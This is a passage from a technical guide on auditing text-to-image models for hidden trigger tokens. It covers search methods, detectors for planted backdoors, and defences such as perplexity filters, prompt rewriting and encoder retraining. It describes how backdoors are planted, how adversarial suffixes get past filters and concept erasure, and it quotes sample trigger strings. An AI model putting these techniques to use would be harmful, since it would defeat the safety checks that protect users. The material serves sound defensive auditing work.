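| Share of pictures that show the target when the prompt asks for it | Success if Δ is negative | Success if Δ is zero or positive |
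|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 60% | 17% |
| Less than 90% | 17% | 5% |

Each cell contains only 19 to 31 sentence pairs, but the pattern was similar on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where rates ranged from 6% to 55%.

In the formula as printed, a negative Δ means that the input is closer to the blank sentence than the target is. Surprisingly, this implies that it should be easier to move the picture away from the model's default than toward it. This reading is uncertain because one passage in the paper swaps the meanings of the symbols for input and target. With the meanings swapped, a negative Δ would favour moves toward the default.

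Most of the published examples fit the formula as printed. A human dancing in the rain became a robot in 60% of searches, but the robot never became a human. A fish in an aquarium became a turtle in 90%, and the reverse never worked. This is possibly because "human" adds little to what the rest of the sentence already suggests, so "robot" easily outweighs it, but not the reverse. The swan and the horse seem to be an exception, since a swan is the more usual animal on a lake. The direction remains uncertain, though, because common sense is only a rough guide to distances in the encoder.

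The study measures replacement, and many of its suffixes name the target, such as "2 ': embarrassing robot thankfully" for the robot. The study therefore shows how hard it is to override a prompt even with plain words, and only indirectly how meaningless triggers behave. Still, a concept that the model draws unreliably on request is likely to be a poor target for a trigger, and a trigger may work less well on some captions than on others.

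The type of concept also matters. Attempts to change "a red car" to a blue one always failed, but some other adjectives, such as "roaring" and "sleeping" for a lion, could be swapped in at least one direction. A colour has to attach to a particular object, and the original colour word is still in the prompt. Snow and oil paint may be easier targets because they can affect the whole picture and usually have no competing word in the prompt.

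### From the text vectors to the picture

A trigger at the front of a prompt can affect a CLIP-based generator through its own vectors, the vectors of the caption's words, and the vectors of the end marker and padding. *Padding Tone* (2025) measured how much some of these vectors matter by replacing part of a prompt's row of vectors with vectors from a row of pure padding, then comparing the new pictures with the normal ones. It used 500 prompts with ten pictures each.

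In Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, the padding had almost no influence, and the end marker's vector was nearly enough by itself to make the picture match the prompt. With only that vector, the average CLIP similarity between picture and prompt was 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.30 in SDXL, compared with 0.33 and 0.34 for the full row. CLIP scores cover a narrow range, so these small drops may reflect a larger loss of detail, especially in SDXL.

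This is probably the best explanation for why SGS works, since it compares prompts by their end-marker vectors. If a few odd tokens move that vector close to the one for "oil painting A man helps a woman on a bike", the generator receives much of the same guidance, even if the tokens look meaningless. The caption's vectors can still help preserve the man and the bike. *Padding Tone* did not test Stable Diffusion 1.4, but that model fills the rest of the row with copies of the end marker, which may increase the marker's influence.

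In the early latent diffusion model with a BERT encoder, however, the padding contains part of the prompt's meaning. *Padding Tone* attributes this to training the encoder together with the image generator. Zhai and colleagues also found triggers in this type of model.

In FLUX, the text encoder leaves the padding empty, but the image network stores information there while it generates the picture. Pictures made from the padding alone had a CLIP similarity of 0.72 to the normal pictures, compared with 0.46 for an empty prompt. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the picture made from the padding had a cosy style but did not match the prompt well. A style trigger might therefore act partly through the padding, although the experiment did not test triggers.

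An auditor can test which of these routes a particular trigger uses. The auditor encodes a caption once with the trigger and once with the same number of random tokens, so that all positions match, then copies one group of vectors at a time from the triggered encoding into the random one and generates a picture. If copying only the vectors for the end marker and padding produces the snow, the trigger acts mainly through the summary of the prompt. If copying only the vectors for the caption's words produces it, the trigger has changed the meaning of those words.

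### In what sense triggers are meaningless

An effective trigger has a meaning to the model. SGS selects tokens because they bring the prompt's vector close to that of the explicit prompt. Shahgir and colleagues provide some evidence that the tokens have to contribute content. When they limited the tokens to single ASCII characters, such as letters and punctuation marks, the search could remove things from a picture, including a flower under a bee, but could not turn the flower into a leaf. They suspect that such characters can disturb the text vector but can't add information to it.

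A word filter blocks only the words on its list, so it lets through other ordinary words as well as gibberish. A filter that blocks only "castle" will let "palace" through, so passing a filter is no evidence that a trigger is gibberish.

Readers differ in whether they find a trigger meaningless, so an auditor has to test it. For example, the auditor can show the trigger to 20 people and ask them to choose the concept from a list of ten. If everyone guessed, six or more would be right only about 1% of the time. If six or more do choose correctly, the trigger may still get past a filter, but a careful buyer of a prompt has a fair chance of noticing it.

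## Running the audit and reading its result

Zhai and colleagues recommend that users search their own models for triggers before deployment, but they give neither a full procedure nor a pass mark. The protocol proposed below combines their search and their measure with the controls both need. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and its thresholds are matters of judgement.

### The protocol

1. List the target concepts. For each one, write the explicit prompts and the list of excluded words, and decide in advance which result would count as a failure.
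2. Run at least five searches per concept for each trigger length. Lengths of two, three and four tokens make 15 searches per concept.
3. Choose one trigger per concept, using only captions from the search collection.
4. Generate pictures from held-out prompts under four conditions: the original prompt, the prompt with random tokens, the prompt with the trigger, and the explicit prompt. Use the same seeds for all four.
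5. Score each picture for the target concept and for the original content.
6. Ask people to label a random sample of the pictures, without telling them which condition each picture came from.
7. Record everything another auditor would need to repeat the test, including the searches that failed.

Seven concepts require 105 searches. Plain SGS takes a minute per search, or just under two hours in total. Checking 20 candidates per position increases the time to half an hour per search, or a little over two days in total.

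The auditor must not use the held-out prompts to choose the trigger, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. For example, if all 15 triggers are equally strong and each measured SemSR has a standard error of 0.03, the highest score will be about 0.05 above the true value on average.

Each held-out prompt should get its own random tokens, so that one odd sequence can't distort the baseline. This gives a good average but doesn't show how strong the strongest random sequences are. Generating images for thousands of sequences would take too long, but the text encoder can compute the search loss of 10,000 random sequences on 32 captions in about five minutes. If the trigger's loss is lower than all of theirs, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 10,000 random sequences would reach a loss as low.

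The pass mark depends on the concept and on how many people use the model. An operator may tolerate a trigger that puts snow in half the pictures, while for a harmful concept one picture in a thousand may be too many. OpenAI reports in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that people create 4 billion images a week with its products, so one prohibited picture per million would come to 4,000 a week. An audit can measure how often a trigger works but not how often people will use it, so the operator has to estimate usage separately.

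Auditors should record exactly which weights, tokenizer and generation settings they used, and the final loss of every search. For harmful concepts, they should publish only aggregate results.

### A worked example for snow

Suppose the auditor tests a four-token snow trigger on 200 held-out prompts with four seeds and all four conditions. This makes 200 × 4 × 4 = 3,200 pictures, which take about four and a half hours to generate at five seconds each. CLIP scores them against the snow sentence, and a question-answering model checks separately for snow and for the original subject. All the scores in this example are invented:

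| Condition | Average CLIP similarity | Snow visible | Original subject kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.180 | 4% | 96% | 4% |
| Random tokens | 0.181 | 5% | 93% | 4% |
| Trigger | 0.236 | 78% | 88% | 70% |
| Explicit prompt | 0.255 | 94% | 94% | 89% |

The trigger's SemSR is (0.236 − 0.180) / (0.255 − 0.180) = 0.75, compared with 0.01 for the random tokens. The trigger also removes the original subject from some pictures.

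The four seeds help to show whether the trigger works about 70% of the time on every prompt, or reliably on some prompts and never on others:

| Seeds that gave both snow and the subject | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 90 | 45 | 25 | 15 | 25 |

If the trigger had the same 70% chance of working on every picture, it would fail with all four seeds on only one or two of the 200 prompts. It failed on 25, so it is less likely to work on some prompts than on others. The auditor should read those 25. If most of them describe indoor scenes, the report should give separate results for indoor and outdoor prompts.

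Pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the 800 triggered pictures carry less information than 800 independent ones. The bootstrap therefore has to resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's 16 pictures together. For the share of pictures with both snow and the subject, the middle 95% of the bootstrap results runs from about 65% to 75%. Resampling single pictures would give 67% to 73%, which is too narrow. For SemSR, suppose resampling by prompt gives 0.69 to 0.80.

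Using 800 prompts with one seed each would take the same compute and give a valid interval of about 67% to 73%. But the auditor could not tell whether the trigger failed because of a resistant prompt or an unlucky seed.

People now label a random sample of the triggered pictures. Suppose the question-answering model passed 95% of the pictures that people accept and 20% of those they reject. The corrected share is (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.67, with an interval of about 60% to 73%. This interval is somewhat too narrow, because the 95% and the 20% are themselves estimates from the sample.

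The auditor can then conclude that, with these settings, this model has a four-token trigger that adds snow to about two thirds of the pictures from prompts like those tested while keeping the subject. The trigger changes the CLIP score about three quarters as much as naming snow openly does, and random tokens barely change it. The result is a lower bound on the model's weakness, because a better search might find a stronger trigger. The result doesn't cover other concepts or other kinds of prompts.

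### When the search finds nothing

An empty search may simply have been too weak, so how much it should change the auditor's mind depends on its sensitivity s, the share of existing triggers that it finds. If the auditor starts out thinking that a trigger exists with probability p, the probability after an empty search is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

With p = 0.5, an empty search with 90% sensitivity lowers the probability to 9%. A search with 30% sensitivity lowers it only to 41%, so the auditor has learned little.

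The auditor can estimate the sensitivity with positive controls, which are known triggers that the search should recover. The simplest control is to run the snow search without excluding any words. If it doesn't return "snow" or a close synonym, the code probably contains a mistake. This control is too easy to show much else, so the auditor can also take a trigger from an earlier audit of the same encoder and check whether new searches from random starts reach a loss as low as that trigger's.

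The auditor can also plant a harmless trigger in a copy of the model and have a colleague who doesn't know the trigger run the search. In a larger test with planted triggers, *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) evaluated a scanner on 840 LoRAs, small add-on files for image models, each with a known backdoor. The scanner ranked a token from the right trigger first for 89.4% of the LoRAs and in the top five for 99.4%. Finding any one token of a multi-token trigger counted as a success, so the rate for complete triggers may be lower.

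Controls don't always need an altered model. Zheng and Fang tested their method, EmbGA, on six concepts that the prompt left out, such as a female professor when the prompt mentions only a professor. For each case, they used Midjourney to generate 500 pictures from prompts that named the concept. They gave the search only the pictures and the prompt without the concept, and used the known answer only to judge the result. This kind of search can also help an auditor find concepts that the protocol misses because they aren't on the auditor's list. If a model's pictures keep showing something the prompts don't mention, EmbGA may produce a description that the auditor can add to the list.

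A planted control has to be in the part of the model that the search examines. SGS compares only text vectors, so it could in principle find a backdoor like Rickrolling, which alters the text encoder. VillanDiffusion, another published attack, alters the image network and leaves the text encoder unchanged. Its trigger has the same text vector as in a clean model, so SGS cannot detect it. An SGS search that finds nothing is therefore no evidence against backdoors in the image network.

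Planted triggers can also be harder to find than natural ones. According to *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, a 2025 paper on detecting backdoors, attackers typically make a backdoor respond only when all its trigger tokens appear together. Finding two of three tokens would then not improve the search's score. But Liu and Zhang found that most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens with similar embeddings, could also activate the backdoor. The difficulty evidently varies, so it makes sense to use about 20 controls of different strengths. If the search recovers 18 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval of 68% to 99%.

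Repeating the search makes the audit more likely to find a trigger if one exists. AutoPrompt's success rate on GPT-2 was 29%. If each run found an existing trigger at that rate, and the runs were independent, the chance of missing it in every run would be 18% after five runs and 3% after ten.

A budget curve shows whether more searching would be likely to help. It plots the lowest loss so far against the number of completed searches. In this invented example, random tokens have an average loss of 0.45 per caption, and triggers with a visible effect have a loss below 0.25:

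| Completed searches | 1 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss, concept A | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Lowest loss, concept B | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

For concept A, the curve has been flat since the 15th search. More runs of the same method are unlikely to find a trigger, though a different method might. For concept B, the loss is still falling, so the auditor should continue. B looked safer after 15 searches, which is a good reason not to compare concepts at a single small budget. The same applies to methods. Zheng and Fang compared seven methods at two budgets and report that EmbGA scored highest at the larger one.

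Null results need particular care if the developer has tried to remove the concept from the model. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) cites earlier audits in which auditors brought back a concept that no longer appeared under standard prompts by modifying only the text vectors, not the model's weights. In such a model the explicit prompt may produce no snow either, which makes the denominator of SemSR nearly zero. The auditor then has to take the explicit pictures from the original model.

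The record of a null result should state the search effort and the control results, for example, "60 searches found no trigger for this concept, and the same procedure recovered 18 of 20 controls."

### Telling a natural trigger from a planted one

When a search finds a trigger, the auditor still has to find out whether someone planted it. The auditor first compares the hash, a short fingerprint, of the model's weights file with the hash of the developer's official release. If they match, nobody has changed the weights since the release.

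If the downloaded model differs from the official version, the auditor can run the trigger on the official version (the clean checkpoint) with the same prompts and seeds. Suppose the trigger has a SemSR of 0.80 on the downloaded model. If it scores 0.78 on the clean checkpoint, the association was already there. If it scores 0.02, the association must come from later changes. If it scores 0.45, later training probably strengthened an existing association.

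Swapping parts between the two models can show where the change is. If the snow still appears when the downloaded text encoder is used with the clean image network, the change is in the encoder. This works only if the two versions are similar enough for their parts to fit together.

A planted trigger can have a legitimate purpose. Someone who publishes a LoRA for winter scenes may choose an unusual word to activate it and state that word in the description. Owners also plant triggers as watermarks to prove later that a model is theirs. *Cert-LAS* (2026) examined two such watermarking methods and found that an auditor can detect their triggers because the words fit badly into the prompt and change the pictures. The auditor should therefore check what the trigger produces and whether the publisher disclosed it.

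For LoRAs, Liu and Zhang's scanner makes the comparison with the base model directly and doesn't need to generate pictures. It relies on a side effect of training. Each training prompt that contains the trigger changes the LoRA's weights in a direction related to the trigger token's vector, and over many prompts these changes add up. The scanner puts every token in CLIP's vocabulary into templates such as "a photo of" followed by the token. For the image network, it then computes

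‖ΔW h‖

where h is the token's text vector, ΔW is the change that the LoRA makes to the weights, and the bars denote length. A token that appeared in many of the training prompts gives an unusually large value. If the LoRA also alters the text encoder, the scanner measures how far each token's vector has moved. A scan takes between 0.4 and 3.4 seconds.

The scanner flagged 96.55% of the 840 backdoored LoRAs and 10.95% of 840 popular harmless ones. It did worst on VillanDiffusion, where it caught 80%. Most of its alarms would be false if backdoors were rare. If 1% of 10,000 LoRAs had a backdoor, the scanner would catch about 97 of the 100 but also flag about 1,084 harmless files, so only 8% of its alarms would be correct. It is therefore better for choosing files to inspect more closely than for rejecting them. It also can't find natural triggers in the base model, because the LoRA's training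 didn't create them.

### Detectors that examine a prompt

Without a clean checkpoint, the auditor can use a detector that examines how the model processes a suspicious prompt. Three recent detectors use different signals, but all require access to the model's internal values.

*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes NaviT2I, a detector that uses neuron activations. Zhai also led the work on universal semantic triggers. NaviT2I replaces one content token at a time with padding and runs only the first denoising step. It measures how much the activations in the image network change and divides this by the change in the text vectors. If one token has a far larger effect than most of the others, the detector flags the prompt. This takes about 1.2 seconds per prompt, roughly a sixth of the time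 needed to generate an image on the same graphics card.

The threshold is the average score of clean prompts plus 1.2 standard deviations. If those scores follow a normal distribution, the detector will flag about 11.5% of clean prompts. An operator who screens every prompt would probably find this rate too high, but an auditor checking a handful of suspicious prompts can accept it.

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SET, a detector that uses attention, the mechanism by which each part of the picture draws on the prompt's tokens. SET multiplies the attention scores by factors from 0.2 to 20 and measures how the result changes during the first five denoising steps. It learns the normal range of these changes from 1,000 clean prompts and flags any prompt whose changes fall outside that range.

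*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents NDDL, a detector that monitors the whole generation process. It learns from clean prompts how attention, the unfinished picture and the predicted noise usually change from one step to the next. It flags a prompt as suspicious if these changes differ too much from what it predicts. To locate the trigger, NDDL replaces each word with several words that carry little meaning and checks whether the prompt then looks more normal. It correctly identified every trigger token in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of prompts with a whole-sentence trigger.

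The papers report accuracy and AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is chance level and 100% is perfect. About half the test prompts contained a trigger, so guessing would also give about 50% accuracy.

| Detector | Image model | Attack settings | Average AUROC | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
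| NaviT2I | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 8 | 96.3 | 89.3% | 71.7% |
| SET | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5 | 95.1 | 84.8% | 64.9% |
| NDDL | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 98.2 | 98.1% | 96.8% |

NDDL has the best figures, but each paper used a different set of attacks. SET's lowest accuracy, 64.9%, comes from an attack whose trigger is a sentence structure, and NDDL was not tested on that attack. SET's AUROC there is still 92.9, so it ranks the prompts well but puts the threshold in the wrong place. If it wrongly flagged 5% of clean prompts, it caught only about 35% of the triggered ones. NaviT2I's AUROC on the same attack was just 54.9, barely better than chance.

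Results for a single detector also vary between papers. On EvilEdit, an attack that changes how the image network processes certain words, NaviT2I's AUROC is 85.5 in the NaviT2I paper, 70.8 in the paper on SET and 95.5 in the paper on NDDL. The paper on NDDL used a different version of Stable Diffusion and prompts from real users, which may explain part of the gap. Because these figures differ by almost 25 points, an auditor should measure the detector's accuracy on the audited model, using planted controls, rather than rely on a published figure.

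This matters even more for newer image networks. Against Rickrolling, NDDL's accuracy fell from 98.2% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 91.2% on version 3.5, which uses a transformer, and its AUROC fell from 98.1 to 92.7. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* also describes backdoors that respond to a prompt's meaning instead of fixed words, so a detector that looks for individual trigger tokens may miss them.

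The main weakness of all three papers, for telling natural triggers from planted ones, is that they tested only planted triggers. A natural trigger also consists of a few odd tokens with a large effect, so the detectors may flag it too. NaviT2I might be less likely to do so because it divides by the change in the text vectors, which is large for a natural trigger. But the division doesn't guarantee this, since NaviT2I also catches Rickrolling, which works through the text vectors too.

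An auditor can test this by finding natural triggers on a model with a trusted clean checkpoint and running the detectors on them. If a detector flags most of these natural triggers, its alarm on the suspicious model is not evidence of tampering. If it flags few of them but most of the planted controls, its alarm is evidence of tampering.

### What developers report about their own tests

Developers of image generators publish safety tests, but in widely varying detail. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes tests with prompts OpenAI wrote to provoke prohibited pictures in categories such as violence, sexual content and extremism. It doesn't mention a search for triggers or a comparison with random tokens.

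The tests cover the complete service, including its checks of the prompt before generation and of the finished picture. A prohibited picture got through for 1.09% of prompts with one version of the model and 1.41% with the other, compared with 1.64% for the previous generation. OpenAI compared the generations with McNemar's test, which uses the same prompts for both models and counts only those where the outcomes differ. None of the differences in these rates was statistically significant. An auditor could use the same test to compare two versions of a model with one trigger, but should use only one seed per prompt because the test treats the pairs as independent.

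Some categories contain few prompts. For extremism, neither version of Images 2.5 let a prohibited picture through, but the percentages in the card fit a set of only 39 prompts. With no failures in 39 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. OpenAI notes that the results apply to a fixed set of prompts and that sample sizes affect their precision. A gradient search instead looks for new inputs that work on the particular model, including strings that nobody would think of writing.

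OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a newer card for Images 2.6, released in November 2026, and summarises it as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. Google DeepMind's public descriptions are more general. The model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* mentions "a range of evaluations and red teaming activities" (red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). The product page for the same model, also called Nano Banana 2, lists the subjects as content safety, child safety and representation. These descriptions are too broad to show whether the testers looked for triggers.

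Adding trigger results to such a card would take little space. For each class of concept, the developer could state how many searches it ran, what share of the controls those searches recovered, and how often the strongest trigger worked on held-out prompts, both with and without the service's filters. A trigger that works on the model alone may have no effect on what users see once the filters are applied.

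## Reducing the effect of triggers

An operator whose audit finds a strong trigger can act on the prompt, the text encoder or the finished picture. Zhai and colleagues tested no defence, but they argue that triggers are harder to defend against because they work in several positions in a prompt. No later study seems to have tested a defence against universal semantic triggers, so the evidence on defences comes from related attacks, most of them fitted to a single prompt.

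### Blocking known sequences

The simplest repair is to refuse any prompt that contains a trigger found in the audit. This rarely blocks ordinary users, because hardly anyone types the same four odd tokens by chance.

Blocking known triggers also achieves little. Changing one token of a four-token trigger gives about 196,000 variants, some of which may work too, and an attacker can always run a new search. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Yang and colleagues found four different suffixes that turn other objects into birds. Three contain "rwby", so blocking that word would stop them but not the fourth, "favorable bul reed tit". It would also block prompts from fans of the animated series RWBY.

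### Flagging improbable text

A filter can instead look for text to which a language model assigns low probability. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would be choosing among at each step.

Suppose a prompt has 12 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 50 and a four-token trigger in which each token has a probability of 1 in 50,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is

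50^(12/16) × 50,000^(4/16) ≈ 281

With 60 ordinary tokens it falls to 77, which is hard to distinguish from the value for a normal prompt. A filter that examines four tokens at a time measures 50,000 in both cases, so it is the better choice against triggers.

In language models, such filters work well against nonsense text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested one on emails with hidden instructions for Google's Gemini. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that inserts unreadable tokens, but poorly against one that writes readable text.

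Perplexity filters can wrongly flag harmless prompts from users with unusual vocabulary. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) notes that technical, multilingual and jargon-heavy text can also have high perplexity. Image prompts often contain artists' names, foreign words and art terms. A rare surname may split into four tokens, which a filter with a four-token window could flag as a trigger.

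In *Erased but Exploitable* (2026), a gibberish detector flagged every prompt from Ring-A-Bell, an attack that produces incoherent text, but also 51% of the human-written prompts in I2P, a standard test set. I2P prompts tend to produce inappropriate pictures, so the rate for ordinary users may differ. Average perplexity separated the two groups better, at 4,736 for Ring-A-Bell and 505 for I2P. The gibberish detector flagged only 26% of the prompts from a newer attack that writes fluent sentences.

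A perplexity filter would therefore probably catch many triggers of the kind SGS finds, but it would also raise many false alarms. Attackers could respond by searching for more readable sequences, which a careful buyer of a prompt is more likely to notice.

### Rewriting the prompt

A service can also have a language model rewrite every prompt before the text encoder receives it. This removes the trigger if the model drops the odd tokens, but if it interprets them instead, it may describe the concept explicitly, for example by turning "migration reed" into "a flock of birds over a marsh".

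The only evidence on whether prompt rewriting stops short token suffixes is anecdotal. DALL-E 3 rewrites prompts automatically, and Yang and colleagues note that this makes their suffixes harder to transfer. They report two suffixes that still worked, one changing a person into a bird and the other a knife into a dog. They give no success rate, so it is unclear whether rewriting stops most suffixes or only some.

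Rewriting prompts works less well when the user wants exact words in the picture, such as the text on a shop sign, because changing those words would defeat the purpose of the request. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) found that rewriting with GPT-5.4 removed most unsafe content from direct instructions, but much less from text that the picture had to show.

Users also lose control over their prompts. *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025) warns that forced rewriting would "correct" legitimate requests, such as an anatomy illustration or a classical figure study, into something the user did not want. It also argues that a rewriter permissive enough to leave these requests alone would let sophisticated attacks through. The objection seems right for readable attacks but less so for triggers, since removing four meaningless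 tokens rarely changes what the user meant.

Several methods change less of the prompt:

- Mask-and-fill hides tokens and lets a language model fill the gaps with more probable ones. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), it made text classifiers more robust to altered words. In an image prompt it might replace a trigger, but also an unusual name.
- *PurifyGen* (2025) replaces only the vectors of tokens that it rates as risky, because changing the whole prompt would damage the harmless part. A trigger whose tokens work only in combination may contain no token that looks risky.
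- *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a protective suffix, learned from many harmful prompts, that makes classifiers rate both text and picture as harmless. This is much like a universal trigger used for defence. In CLIP it would share the weakness of triggers at the end of a prompt.

The last two target harmful content, so they would do nothing about a trigger for snow.

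### Checking the encoder's output

*SafeGuider* (2025) provides the closest test of a defence against inserted nonsense. Its classifier labels a prompt as safe or unsafe using the vector at the end marker, the same vector that SGS is designed to steer. It was trained on 9,275 ordinary captions, 8,585 harmful prompts in readable language and 2,000 meaningless sequences that produce harmful pictures.

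The following table compares it with other checks on three sets of meaningless sequences, all aimed at sexual content, and on two sets of ordinary captions:

| Check | Nonsense prompts missed | Ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 26–70% | 1% |
| Azure content moderator | 2–35% | 0.15–2% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 2–15% | 29–35% |
| GuardT2I | 1–18% | 48–73% |
| Stable Diffusion's image checker | 7–53% | 0.6–2.3% |
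| SafeGuider | 0–1.1% | 0.15–0.7% |

SafeGuider had an advantage on one of the three sets because its training data included other sequences from the same source. It also did best on the two sets that were new to it. The percentages reported for those two are consistent with no misses in 243 prompts and one miss in 218. With so few prompts, the true miss rate could still be one or two per cent. At OpenAI's volume of 4 billion images a week, false alarms on 0.15% to 0.7% of prompts would affect 6 to 28 million images.

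SafeGuider edits the prompts it flags instead of refusing them. It tests how much safer the prompt becomes without each token, then searches for a subset of the tokens that is safe and still similar to the original prompt. This suits triggers well, because the best solution is often to delete the trigger and keep the caption.

Such a classifier should be hard for SGS to evade when the concept is harmful, because SGS imitates the explicit prompt, which the classifier ought to recognise. The same imitation makes the check useless for snow, because the vector of a successful trigger resembles that of an ordinary request for snow. A classifier retrained to flag the trigger would also flag everyone who types "snow".

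An operator could instead have a language model rewrite the prompt using only what the text clearly asks for, then compare the encoder's vectors for the two versions. If the original's vector is much closer to the vector for "snow" than the rewrite's is, the prompt probably contains something that a reader wouldn't see. Nobody seems to have tested this on triggers.

### Making the encoder ignore small changes

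Retraining the text encoder could reduce the effect of a trigger without examining each prompt. The best-documented attempt for CLIP is LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), the method in *Robustness in Both Domains*. It trains the encoder to give a slightly altered text the vector that the original encoder gave the unaltered one:

minimise, over the encoder's weights, Σᵢ max ‖f₀(Sᵢ) − f(Sᵢ′)‖²

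Here f₀ is the original encoder, f is the encoder being trained, Sᵢ is a caption and Sᵢ′ is the same caption with one character inserted, deleted or replaced. Taking the maximum makes the encoder train on the most damaging change.

Finding that change exactly would take too long, so LEAF approximates it in two steps. It first tries a space at 50 random positions and keeps the position where the vector moves furthest. It then tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one that moves the vector furthest. The main training run went through 80,000 captions 30 times.

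In one test, CLIP sorted news texts from the AG-News collection into four categories by choosing the category whose example picture had the vector most similar to the text's. When an attacker could change one character per text, accuracy was 44.5% with the original text encoder and 63.3% with LEAF. Accuracy on unaltered texts hardly changed. Training on random changes instead of damaging ones still produced 9.9 points of the roughly 19-point gain.

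LEAF encoders also reduced the damage to the pictures. With the original encoders in SDXL, changing two characters lowered the average CLIP score between caption and picture from 31.90 to 24.65. With LEAF encoders, the score fell from 31.80 to 27.14, a drop about a third smaller. When no characters were changed, LEAF encoders scored almost as high as the originals.

This is not evidence that LEAF works against triggers. Its image-generation tests change at most four characters, whereas adding "rwby migration reed mone" to a prompt inserts 25. *Robustness in Both Domains* did not study changes to whole tokens, because these often change the meaning of a sentence.

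Triggers are hard to train away because inserted words should normally change the picture. Even a one-character change can call for a different picture, as when "bear" becomes "beer". LEAF therefore excludes changes that create new English words. Without this restriction, the encoder learned to ignore differences that matter. The vectors for different objects moved closer together, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, fell from 74.7% to 65.5%.

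Training an encoder to ignore any four inserted tokens would be even worse, because it would also learn to ignore short meaningful phrases such as "in heavy snow". A more selective approach would train only on triggers found by a search. The encoder would learn to give each triggered caption the vector of the same caption without the trigger, while keeping its old vectors for explicit prompts and ordinary captions. After each round of training, another search would find new triggers to train on. It is unknown how many rounds this would take, or whether the searches would ever stop finding triggers.

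### Unlearning a trigger or a whole concept

*Sealing The Backdoor* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) tries a similar approach on planted triggers. It trains only the image network, until the predicted noise and attention maps for the triggered prompt match those for the clean prompt.

The best result for each backdoor came from a different variant of the method. One variant produced clean pictures for 100% of 100 test prompts with a backdoor that adds a patch, and for 85% with one that turns pictures black and white. The other variant managed 98% and 93%, respectively. Image quality stayed about the same or improved slightly.

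This unlearning method requires knowing at least part of the trigger, which an audit would supply. Unlike a planted backdoor, which has a particular trigger, a natural association can have many, and unlearning one may not affect the others. For a natural trigger, the method might therefore only block one sequence inside the model. The training could also weaken the effect of ordinary words that occur in the trigger.

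Removing the whole concept avoids this problem. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that alternates between searching for an added vector that brings the concept back and changing the text encoder so that the vector no longer works. A set of 243 prompts about other things helps to preserve the model's other abilities.

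For Van Gogh's style, an attack that searches for adversarial prompts succeeded in 2% of cases, compared with 36% against the best earlier method in the comparison. The average score for how well pictures matched ordinary captions fell only from 0.311 to 0.308. Part of the protection carried over when an encoder was used in other models without retraining. With an encoder trained to erase nudity, attack success fell from 96% to 16% on the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90% to 61% on DreamShaper.

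Erasing a concept prevents users from generating it deliberately. That may be acceptable for some harmful content, but users still want oil paintings and winter scenes.

### Checking the finished picture

A check on the finished picture doesn't depend on which trigger produced it, so it can catch new triggers, but the operator has to know what to look for. *SafeGuider* reports that Stable Diffusion's image checker missed 7% of one set of nonsense prompts aimed at sexual content, but 94% of the related set aimed at other harmful themes. A question-answering model would cover more concepts, but only those the operator thinks to ask about.

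Even a perfect detector doesn't help with snow, oil paint or a person's apparent ethnicity, because a picture isn't faulty just for containing them. The fault is that the user didn't ask for them, which a single picture often can't show. The prompt "A man rides a bike" doesn't specify the weather, so one snowy picture could be chance, but 80 snowy pictures out of 100 could not.

Ordinary quality scores are also poor at finding such shifts. *DefaultShift* (2026) examined how faster versions of image generators differ in what they draw when the prompt leaves a choice open, such as the colour of an object. Changes in CLIP score, aesthetic score and three other common measures each explained at most 5% of the variation in colour shifts. Naming the colour in the prompt reduced the shift by 74% to 90%. This suggests that users can protect the details they care about by stating them, but the study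 didn't involve triggers, and a trigger could still override what the prompt states.

To detect a diffuse shift, an operator has to compare many pictures generated from prompts with and without the suspicious tokens. This is practical in an audit or when investigating a purchased prompt, but it takes too much compute to do for every request.

### Searching again after the repair

Testing the old triggers on the repaired model shows only whether they still work. An attacker who knows about the repair will look for new ones, so the auditor has to repeat the search on that model.

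How well a concept appears to have been removed can depend heavily on the prompts used to test the model. *Erased but Exploitable* tested a model from which a method called Receler had removed golf balls. Fifty prompts containing the words "golf ball" produced no golf balls, and the older Ring-A-Bell attack succeeded in 8% of cases. Two versions of a new search, in which a language model revised the prompts using scores for the pictures, succeeded in 86% and 92%.

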